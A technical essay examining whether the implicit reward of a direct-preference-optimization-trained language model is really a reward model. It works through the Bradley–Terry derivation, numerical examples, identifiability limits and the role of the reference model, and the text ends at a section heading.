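# Is a preference-trained language model really a reward model? Objections to the implicit reward of direct preference optimization

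## What does it mean to say that a language model is "secretly a reward model"?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label marking which response is better. DPO adjusts the model so that the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's is higher than it was in the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

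A reward model is usually a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. RLHF trains one as a separate step, which DPO skips. The DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model" because the model's probabilities still define a reward. To compute it, one divides the probability that the trained model gives a response by the probability the model gave it before DPO training, takes the logarithm, and multiplies by a constant. The result can replace the reward in RLHF's equations. Whether that is enough to call the language model a reward model depends on what one expects a reward model to do.

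In 2026 DPO is usually one stage in a longer training sequence. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe a family of open Swiss models that they trained with DPO after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) rates DPO slightly below reinforcement learning in final quality and says it remains widely used because it is simple.

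### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses.

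Preference data consist of triplets, each with a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (the winner) and a rejected response y_l (the loser). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation, as does most of the field. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. One dataset in the original DPO experiments, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, has 170,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate replies and a human's choice between them.

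Many current preference datasets have no human judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model OLMo 3. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen responses, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The labels record which model wrote each response, and nobody compared the two, though the literature still calls these labels "preferences". A reward fitted to them scores whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, which may or may not be quality.

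Comparisons are not yet numbers. To get from one to the other, nearly all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired trials. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends on the two scores as follows:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

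Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

This is a fairly strong assumption about people. It implies that odds multiply, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one. No Bradley–Terry scores can describe a group of judges who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula also uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO depends on this fact.

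### The two-stage method that DPO replaces

RLHF starts from a model that developers have fine-tuned on good example answers. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference model or π_ref, is the baseline for measuring later changes in probability.

In the first stage developers fit an explicit reward model to the comparisons. The usual design, for which Lambert gives code, takes a language model and adds one linear layer on top. The layer reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and turns it into a single number. Training minimizes the average of

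−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the dataset. This is the negative log-probability of the labels under the Bradley–Terry model, so the network with the lowest loss is the one whose scores make the recorded choices least surprising. Since the loss leaves the overall level of the scores free, developers often shift them afterwards so that they average zero.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) moves the policy toward responses with higher scores. Left to itself this process goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on text of the kind it saw in training, and a policy that drifts far enough will find text with high scores and little merit. The objective therefore includes a charge for drifting:

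maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

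The method works, but it trains more than one large network, and the policy has to keep generating fresh text throughout the second stage. DPO was designed to reach the same optimum without either requirement.

### From reward to policy and back

Suppose first that the reward r is known. Which policy maximizes the objective? The KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, so it can go inside the same average as the reward:

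maximize over π: E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization of E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β]. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge:

minimize over π: E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator. It falls short in one respect: the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values over all responses need not sum to 1. The remedy is to divide it by its own sum, which goes by the name of the partition function:

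Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

After that division the quantity to minimize is a true KL divergence minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, the reward, the reference model and β. And a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). So the best policy is the normalized denominator itself:

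π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues credit it to earlier work. The formula had been of limited practical use because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write. The Apertus models have a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries, which allows more than 10^51 different ten-token responses, and real answers run to hundreds of tokens.

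The new idea was to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms of both sides and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

This is the reward reparameterization, the reward rewritten in terms of the policy that is optimal for it. The first term on the right is easy to compute, since any language model returns the probability of a given response in a single pass. The second is as intractable as before. But it depends on the prompt alone. In the Bradley–Terry model the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, only the difference of their rewards counts, and β log Z(x) drops out:

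P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the mathematics of deep learning, identifies this cancellation as the algebraic reason DPO does not need an explicit reward model.

One substitution remains. Put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_r, and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model. The result is the DPO loss:

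L = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The DPO loss is the same as the loss for the explicit reward model, except that it replaces r(x, y) with β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which is the implicit reward.

The substitution replaces π_r, the exact optimum for a specified reward, with π_θ, a network still in training. This is valid because every policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward. If we insert β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the reward in the formula for the optimal policy, the exponential undoes the logarithm, the reference probabilities cancel, Z(x) equals 1, and the result is π_θ. This holds at every moment of training, including the first, when the policy and reference model are identical and the implicit reward of every response is zero. Since the policy and its implicit reward always agree, training only has to find a policy whose implicit reward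 fits the labels.

In the gradient of the loss, the implicit reward r̂ determines how much weight each pair gets. An update raises the log-probability of the chosen response y_w and lowers that of the rejected response y_l, with a weight of β · σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)). The weight is near zero for a pair that r̂ already orders correctly by a wide margin, and large for a pair that it orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version on summarization, the model degenerated and produced the word "when" dozens of times in a row.

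Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, with each token contributing β times the change in its log-probability. A standard explicit reward model instead returns one number for the whole text. According to *Se-DPO* (2026), which builds a training method on these token contributions, a 2024 follow-up by Rafailov and others showed that DPO also implicitly learns a reward for each token.

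### Three responses worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β = 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. After DPO, the policy gives them 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
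| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.41 |

The implicit reward of A is log 3, about 1.10, which is 1.28 higher than B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B is therefore σ(1.28), so A should win about 78% of their comparisons. By the same calculation, A should beat C 82% of the time, and B should beat C 56% of the time.

B remains the most probable response after training, but A has a much higher implicit reward because the reward measures how much training changed a response's probability, not the final probability itself. Ranking the responses by their trained probabilities alone would wrongly put A second.

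Before the first update, all three rewards were zero, the prediction for every pair was 50%, and the loss on any pair was log 2, or 0.69. With the trained policy, the loss for the label "A over B" is only 0.25, and the weight on that pair in the next update (with β = 1) is 0.22. For the label "B over A", the loss is 1.53 and the weight is 0.78. If 78% of judges prefer A, the updates from the two labels cancel out, and further training on this pair has no net effect.

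The example also works in reverse. Suppose an explicit reward model scores the responses 2.10, 0.82 and 0.59, each one point above the implicit reward. The best policy under the KL penalty is found by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its score, which gives about 0.82, 1.36 and 0.54, and then dividing by their sum, Z, which is 2.72. This gives back the probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The extra point has no effect on the policy because it multiplies each product and Z by the same factor, which the division cancels.

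### What the theorem guarantees

The extra point illustrates the theory in the DPO paper, which defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, that is, if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x) for some function f. The paper then states two lemmas about equivalent reward functions.

Lemma 1 states that equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends it to rankings of more than two responses. Lemma 2 states that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective. In both proofs, the added term f(x) cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction. We therefore cannot use preference data to distinguish equivalent rewards, and we do not need to distinguish them to train a policy.

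An explicit reward model can assign any scores to the responses to a prompt, but DPO's implicit rewards for a prompt can never all be positive. Probabilities sum to 1, so if training makes one response more likely, it must make another less likely. This constraint raises the concern that DPO may search a more limited set of rewards than RLHF does.

By Theorem 1, if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero and β is positive, then every class of equivalent rewards contains a member of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. The proof takes any reward r, forms its optimal policy π_r, and subtracts β log Z(x) from r, which leaves β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so the new reward belongs to the same class as r. The restriction on implicit rewards therefore fixes only their level for each prompt. It rules out the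 reward model with scores 2.10, 0.82 and 0.59, and keeps the equivalent one with 1.10, −0.18 and −0.41.

The phrase "without loss of generality", or its variants in the paper, means that if some reward function can express a pattern of preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, then some policy can express the same pattern through its log-ratio. That policy is the one that perfect reinforcement learning on the reward would have reached. The claim is exact as a statement about what DPO can express.

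The theorem has several other limits. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not apply to judges with circular preferences or to other data that violate the model. It guarantees only that some policy represents the reward, and its derivation allows that policy to be any distribution, whereas real networks can represent only some distributions. It picks out a unique reward in each class only for a given π_ref and β. It also does not cover learning from finite data, where the preference pairs constrain only the rewards of the responses they contain, and the log-ratio on all other responses depends on how the network generalizes. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledged this last gap, listing as a question for future work how a DPO policy generalizes to unfamiliar inputs compared with learning from an explicit reward function.

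### Three readings of the slogan

People who call a DPO-trained policy a reward model may be making any of three claims, each with a different kind of evidence.

On the algebraic reading, the slogan means that the log-ratio takes the place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and that DPO fits it to the comparisons. The derivation proves this, and the slogan's best-known defenders argue for it in this sense. Rafailov and colleagues write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward", and they justify this by the change of variables. Lambert thinks that readers commonly see a loss that trains a policy directly and overlook that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core", so he recommends working through the derivation. In *Lecture 6*, the slides for his course on the same material, he goes further and calls the optimal policy and the reward model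 "two views of the same object", with the reward model "hiding inside the policy the whole time".

A sceptic can object that the algebra applies too widely. Given any two language models that assign every response some probability, one is always optimal when their log-ratio is the reward and the other model is the reference. A model fine-tuned on sea shanties is therefore also the exact solution to a reward-maximization problem, with a reward for sounding like a sea shanty. If that makes it a reward model, then every fine-tuned model is one. The defence is that DPO fits its log-ratio with the same loss and the same data that RLHF uses to fit an explicit reward model, whereas the shanty model's log-ratio isn't fitted to any comparisons. That defence seems right, and it shows that the algebraic reading is informative because the log-ratio is fitted to the labels. The phrase about hiding inside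 the policy somewhat overstates the result, since the reward is a relation between two models and the policy is only one of them.

On the functional reading, a DPO policy is a reward model if its log-ratio works well as one in practice. Developers use reward models to score responses that no one has labelled, so that they can pick the best of many candidates, filter training data or steer reinforcement learning. No derivation can establish that the log-ratio does this well, because a score may fit every training pair and still rank new responses badly. The experiments in the DPO paper do not settle the question either. They measure the quality of the policy's own responses, and a policy can write good responses while its log-ratio is mediocre at scoring responses from other sources. On summaries of Reddit posts, for instance, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's output to the human-written summary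 about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.

Some researchers do use the log-ratio to score responses. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) presents implicit reward models as a convenient source of reward signals because they have no extra output layer to train. It also notes that a related method, which learns from labels of correct and incorrect answers, fits the log-ratio on complete responses, but users then apply it to unfinished ones. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests how reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the log-ratio of a DPO-trained model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO. It averaged 55.38, while an explicit reward model of similar size, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged 69.97. The two also differ in base model and training data, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the implicit form, but the result does show that the theorem doesn't guarantee a good score.

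Developers' practice offers weak support for the same conclusion. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes an online version of DPO, in which the policy keeps producing new responses during training. A separate pairwise reward model compared those responses, and its estimated win probabilities weighted the DPO loss. The extra network may suggest that the policy's own log-ratio is less accurate for comparing responses, but there is also another reason to use one, since a policy that labels its own training data has no outside source of correction.

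On the mechanistic reading, the slogan means that some internal state of the policy carries information about how good a response is, and that the network uses this information in choosing what to write. Such a state would be a reward representation. The words "secretly" and "hiding inside" suggest this reading more than either of the others. In an explicit reward model, the obvious place to look is the last layer, which outputs the score. A DPO policy has no such layer. It outputs probabilities for the next token, and the training program, running outside the network, subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same response from the policy's. In Lambert's version of the code, a comment marks the resulting rewards as "used for logging only", because the program computes them separately for developers to chart and calculates the loss directly from the log-probabilities.

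Neither Lambert nor Rafailov and colleagues argue for the mechanistic reading. The DPO paper does offer "a mechanistic understanding of DPO", but this refers to its analysis of the gradient, which describes how the loss changes the weights but doesn't show what the changed weights compute. The identity holds for any network with the right output probabilities, however it arrives at them. One policy might estimate the quality of a whole answer and choose its words accordingly. Another might have learned thousands of separate habits, such as avoiding certain openings or favouring numbered lists, without forming any overall estimate. If their probabilities agree, so do their implicit rewards. We can therefore calculate a policy's implicit reward without supposing that the network calculates it.

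## Does the trained policy determine a single reward?

Calculating an implicit reward requires a trained policy, a reference model and a value of β. A different reference model would give different scores. Even if everyone agrees on the reference model, the number that the log-ratio assigns to each response may not be the reward the model acquired in training, because other rewards fit the same policy and the same comparisons equally well. Some of them differ in ways that matter to a reader of the scores.

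### The zero point depends on the prompt

Rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt belong to the same equivalence class, and DPO selects the member of each class for which the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses equals 1. Rafailov and colleagues chose this normalization, which is unrelated to how good the responses are, because it makes the optimal policy easy to compute.

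The implicit reward can be higher for a poor response to one prompt than for excellent responses to another. Suppose two prompts have two possible responses each, the reference model gives every response a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. Both responses to the first prompt are excellent, with true rewards of 10, and both responses to the second are poor, with true rewards of 1 and 0. Perfect training leaves the probabilities of the excellent responses at 0.5, so each has an implicit reward of 0. It raises the probability of the better poor response to 0.73, which gives that response an implicit reward of log(0.73/0.5), or 0.38. In general, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses to a prompt is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so the average is highest on the prompts where training changed the policy most. A developer who kept every response above a fixed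 score, using the same score for all prompts, would be selecting partly for how much training changed the policy on each prompt.

This is a weak objection to DPO in particular, because training an explicit reward model also leaves the level of the reward for each prompt undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification of the whole family of preference models. An explicit model trained on comparisons within prompts may give comparable scores across prompts, but its loss would be just as low if it did not. The level can still affect how well reinforcement learning works. Rafailov and colleagues point out that omitting the normalizing term doesn't change the optimum but can make the gradient so noisy that training becomes unstable.

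### β is not in the weights

The two models' weights determine the log-ratio but not β, which is set in the training configuration, so a developer who downloads both models without that configuration cannot work out β. In the example of responses A, B and C, training multiplied the odds of A against B by 3.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies a 78% chance that a judge prefers A to B if β = 1, but only 53% if β = 0.1. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5. Over that range, the implied chance in this example would rise from 52% to 99.8%.

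The order of the responses is the same at every positive β, but the models don't determine whether judges are almost indifferent between A and B or almost unanimous. New comparisons would show which is true, because only one value of β matches a given win rate.

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the scale of the reward, because the policy trades reward against the penalty. If we double the rewards of A, B and C and keep β at 1, the optimal probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.62. The policy stays the same only if β doubles too. Anyone who uses an implicit reward from DPO to train another model, or adds it to a second reward, therefore needs to know the β that goes with it. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often treat scale as harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call adding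 a constant and multiplying by a positive number unproblematic because neither changes which behaviour is best, which is right for an agent that simply maximizes reward.

### Comparisons constrain only the responses they connect

The possible responses to a prompt form a graph, with a line between two responses if a judge has compared them. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparisons fix all the scores up to one shared constant if this graph is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons leads from any response to any other. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant. For the best-fitting scores to be finite, a stronger condition from 1957 must hold. However we divide the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten one in the other.

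Most preference datasets are far from meeting either condition. A typical prompt has two responses and one comparison between them, so its graph has a single line joining those two and leaves the vast number of other possible responses unconnected.

Suppose that judges have compared only A and B, and that A won 78% of the time. The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of A and B only through their ratio, so the earlier policy, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 for A, B and C, fits perfectly, and so does a policy with probabilities of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.92. Under this second policy, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.20, −2.48 and 1.12. A is still 1.28 above B, which matches the labels, but C, which no judge has looked at, now ranks first instead of last.

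In a real network, what happens to C depends on how the network generalizes. The same weights produce the probabilities for every response, so training on some pairs also changes the scores of other responses. How much this helps depends on the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a degree of connectivity that takes generalization into account. For any two scoring functions the model could represent, the disagreement between them on the training pairs is divided by their disagreement on the responses of interest. The degree is the lowest such ratio. When it is low, two very different scoring functions can look almost the same on the training data.

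Pukdee and colleagues also measured it on real datasets. They added a linear reward layer to a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained the layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested every version on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following comparisons that a stronger reward model had relabelled. The margin in the table is the size of the learned score differences.

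| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.77 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.53 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.83 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.26 | 82.2% |

SHP, a set of general comparisons, gave better results than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its much higher connectivity. But the experiment covered only four datasets, and the two safety datasets are not in the order that connectivity would predict. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it matched the test. The experiment used explicit reward layers, but the data would have the same gap if the reward were a log-ratio.

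### Every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio

A more basic objection is that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, a fact the derivation of DPO relies on. Knowing that a particular policy is optimal in this sense therefore gives us no information about it.

A policy π is the only optimum of the KL-penalized objective when the reward is β times π's own log-ratio to the reference model. The one condition is that π gives no probability to responses the reference model could never produce. Ordinary language models meet this condition because their output layer gives every token some probability. Under this reward, π scores exactly zero, and any other policy q scores −β KL(q ‖ π), which is negative.

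The model fine-tuned on sea shanties was optimal for some reward, and so is a policy with no sensible training at all. If we added random noise to all the weights of a DPO-trained model until it wrote gibberish, the damaged model would still be exactly optimal for a reward that favours that gibberish. We could also assign A, B and C the arbitrary probabilities 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. Their implicit rewards would then be −0.69, 0.08 and 0, and this policy would maximize them just as the trained policy maximizes its own.

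The trained policy fits the judges' preferences better than the arbitrary one. If 78% of judges prefer A to B, the trained policy has an average loss of 0.53 on that comparison, while the arbitrary policy has a loss of 0.98, worse than the 0.69 of an untrained model. This supports the defence of the slogan on the grounds that DPO fits the log-ratio to comparisons. But the defence then depends entirely on the fit, because a policy's being optimal for its implicit reward is no evidence that it learned anything. A good fit is evidence only about responses similar to those on which someone has checked it.

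### What behaviour reveals about reward

The same difficulties arose much earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterizing the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it, as The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*, points out. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further criterion, and looked for a reward under which the observed policy did much better than other policies.

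With the KL penalty, a reward of zero everywhere no longer makes every policy optimal. Only the penalty is left, so the reference model is the sole optimum. A policy that differs at all from the reference model must therefore have a reward that varies between responses.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how precisely different kinds of behaviour determine the reward. If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour on a single prompt is consistent with any reward that has the same best response. If it also takes worse actions, with probabilities that fall off exponentially as their value drops, its behaviour narrows down the reward much further, because the probabilities show how much worse each action is. One remaining freedom for such agents is potential shaping, which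 assigns each state an arbitrary number (zero for final states) and adds to every step's reward the discounted number of the state it leads to, minus the number of the state it leaves. When a task consists of one prompt and one complete response, the only state to leave is the prompt, so potential shaping only adds a function of the prompt to the reward, which is exactly the freedom in the DPO theorem.

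So a policy determines its reward quite tightly, provided we know how the reward produced the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann considered the case where we don't. They call the process that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, which may be rational, biased or perverse. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. They prove this with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy.

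Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such planners, even if they seem contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program and show that several degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One combines a planner that greedily takes the most rewarding action with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. The log-ratio is a graded version of this reward, and it explains a policy in much the same way. The paper also shows that an agent that maximizes a reward behaves identically to one that minimizes its negative, and that the two descriptions are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann further claim that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is less secure because it rests on informal argument.

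DPO's derivation avoids the problem by assuming a planner that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and the labels fix the reward's sign by marking one response as chosen. These conventions are reasonable for training a model, but they are not evidence of how the model selects its words. Whether it helps to describe a system as if it maximized a utility is a separate question.

### When the judges do not fit the model

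The judges' labels are also behaviour, and DPO infers a reward from them by assuming that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Results from 2026 show what happens when this assumption is false.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the standard loss then leads to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judges' actual preference rates, where "closest" means having the lowest KL divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. In an experiment with synthetic preferences, they trained one scorer on data that followed the Bradley–Terry model and another on data that didn't, with both datasets built to have the same closest Bradley–Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons each, both scorers came close to those scores. The first scorer's predicted preference rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points and the second's by 6.6, and most of the larger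 error would remain however much data they added.

Because the average depends on how often each pair appears, the same judges can yield different rewards. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example with three items whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. At one setting, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C should be the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C, or about 11 to 1, and they are only 1.5 to 1. When the model is fitted to equal numbers of each comparison, it scores B above A and predicts that judges will prefer A to B only 47% of the time. If the judges' preferences stayed the same but the dataset had twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, A would score highest,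 with a predicted 52% against B.

Xing attributes such patterns to attention. A judge may choose each of two answers half the time because they are equally good, or because the flaw in one is hard to spot. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in reward multiplied by an attention factor, plus a default leaning, for instance towards a familiar format. If the attention factor and the default leaning can both vary from pair to pair, any set of rewards is compatible with any set of preference rates, given suitable defaults. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's result again, applied to the judge instead of the agent. Ruling out defaults helps only partly, because any rewards that agree with the majority on every compared pair will still fit.

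There is some evidence that real judges behave like this. Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. Among 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model could reproduce it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The effect is small, since the best set of scores loses only about 0.003 bits per comparison. When Xing counted ties as half-wins, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles even if no one's attention lapses. Direct evidence of uneven judges comes from a perception task in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the same objective difference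 varied sixfold.

A reward may not measure what anyone values, even if the preference data fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds automatically if one source writes the chosen responses and another, independently, writes the rejected ones. The odds that y is chosen and y′ rejected, rather than the reverse, are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) to p₊(y′)p₋(y), where p₊ and p₋ are the two sources' probabilities for the same prompt. The reward is therefore log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), plus any function of the prompt. The OLMo 3 pairs, with chosen responses from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a small one, have this form if nobody filtered them afterwards. Unlimited data of this kind would determine the reward as fully as comparisons can, but the reward would measure how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given response.

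### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Skalse and colleagues consider an ambiguity in the reward harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same result. Rafailov and colleagues defend DPO on similar grounds, noting that every reward in an equivalence class has the same optimal policy.

This defence of the prompt shift is correct for choosing among responses to a given prompt, with β and the reference model fixed, but it can fail when a response affects what comes next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent on a grid that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. A chatbot that collected an implicit reward for each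 turn would have a similar problem, because adding a larger constant to each reward would favour longer conversations. The shift could also vary with the conversation so far, which the chatbot's earlier turns partly determine.

The scale of the reward is harmless only if the reward and β are kept together. Unconnected comparisons leave a freedom in the reward that matters even for choosing a policy. The two policies that agree on A and B write C 20% and 92% of the time, a difference users would notice. Theorem 1 in the DPO paper doesn't rule this out, because rewards that match only on the compared pairs may belong to different equivalence classes.

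Using the reward to find out what a policy values is more demanding than using it for training. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model cares more about refusing a dangerous request than about getting a sum right. The two responses answer different prompts, so the prompt shift, which hardly matters for training, makes comparing their scores meaningless. The auditor needs β to say how strongly the model favours an honest answer over a flattering one to the same question. β and the reference model together determine the difference between those two scores, but that difference describes how training changed the odds of the two answers. It measures the judges' values only if they compared answers of this kind and noticed what distinguished them. To treat it as a measure of the model's own values, the auditor must also assume that the model chooses its answers as the stipulated planner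 does. The auditor can't test this assumption from the output probabilities, because they would be the same if it were false.

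## What is left of the reward without the reference model?

A developer who deploys a DPO-trained model deploys only the policy. Responses are generated by sampling each token from the policy's probabilities, without computing a log-ratio to the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, so a response can have a high probability because its reward is high or because the reference model already gave it a high probability. We need the reference model to separate the two, because the policy's probabilities give only their product.

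### The choice of reference can reverse the ranking

In the example of responses A, B and C, the log-ratio is much higher for A than for B, but the trained policy produces B five times for every three times it produces A.

The table compares three reference models for the same trained policy, with β = 1: the original, a uniform one that assigns each response a probability of 1/3, and one that swaps the original probabilities of A (0.10) and C (0.30).

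| Response | Trained probability | Reward, original reference | Reward, uniform reference | Reward, A and C exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1.10 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.41 | −0.18 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.41 | −0.51 | 0.69 |

With the uniform reference, B ranks above A, and the predicted share of judges who prefer A to B drops from 78% to 38%. With the third reference, C ranks first and B ranks last.

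The choice of reference model makes the implicit reward more ambiguous than the prompt shift does. Replacing π_ref with another reference π′ adds β log(π_ref(y|x)/π′(y|x)) to the reward of each response. This term usually varies between responses to the same prompt, which puts the new reward in a different equivalence class. For any bounded reward r, a reference proportional to π(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β) makes r the implicit reward of the policy, up to a prompt shift, so a policy without a specified reference is compatible with every ranking of its responses.

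If a uniform distribution replaces the reference model, the implicit reward depends on what the distribution is uniform over. If every response up to some maximum length is equally likely, the reward is the policy's log-probability plus a constant, and it tends to favour short responses. If every next token is equally likely, a response of n tokens has a reference probability of 1/Vⁿ, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Dividing the policy's probability by this adds log V to the reward for each token, or 11.8 for the Apertus vocabulary. A typical token's log-probability subtracts far less than that, so the longest response nearly always gets the highest reward.

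### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

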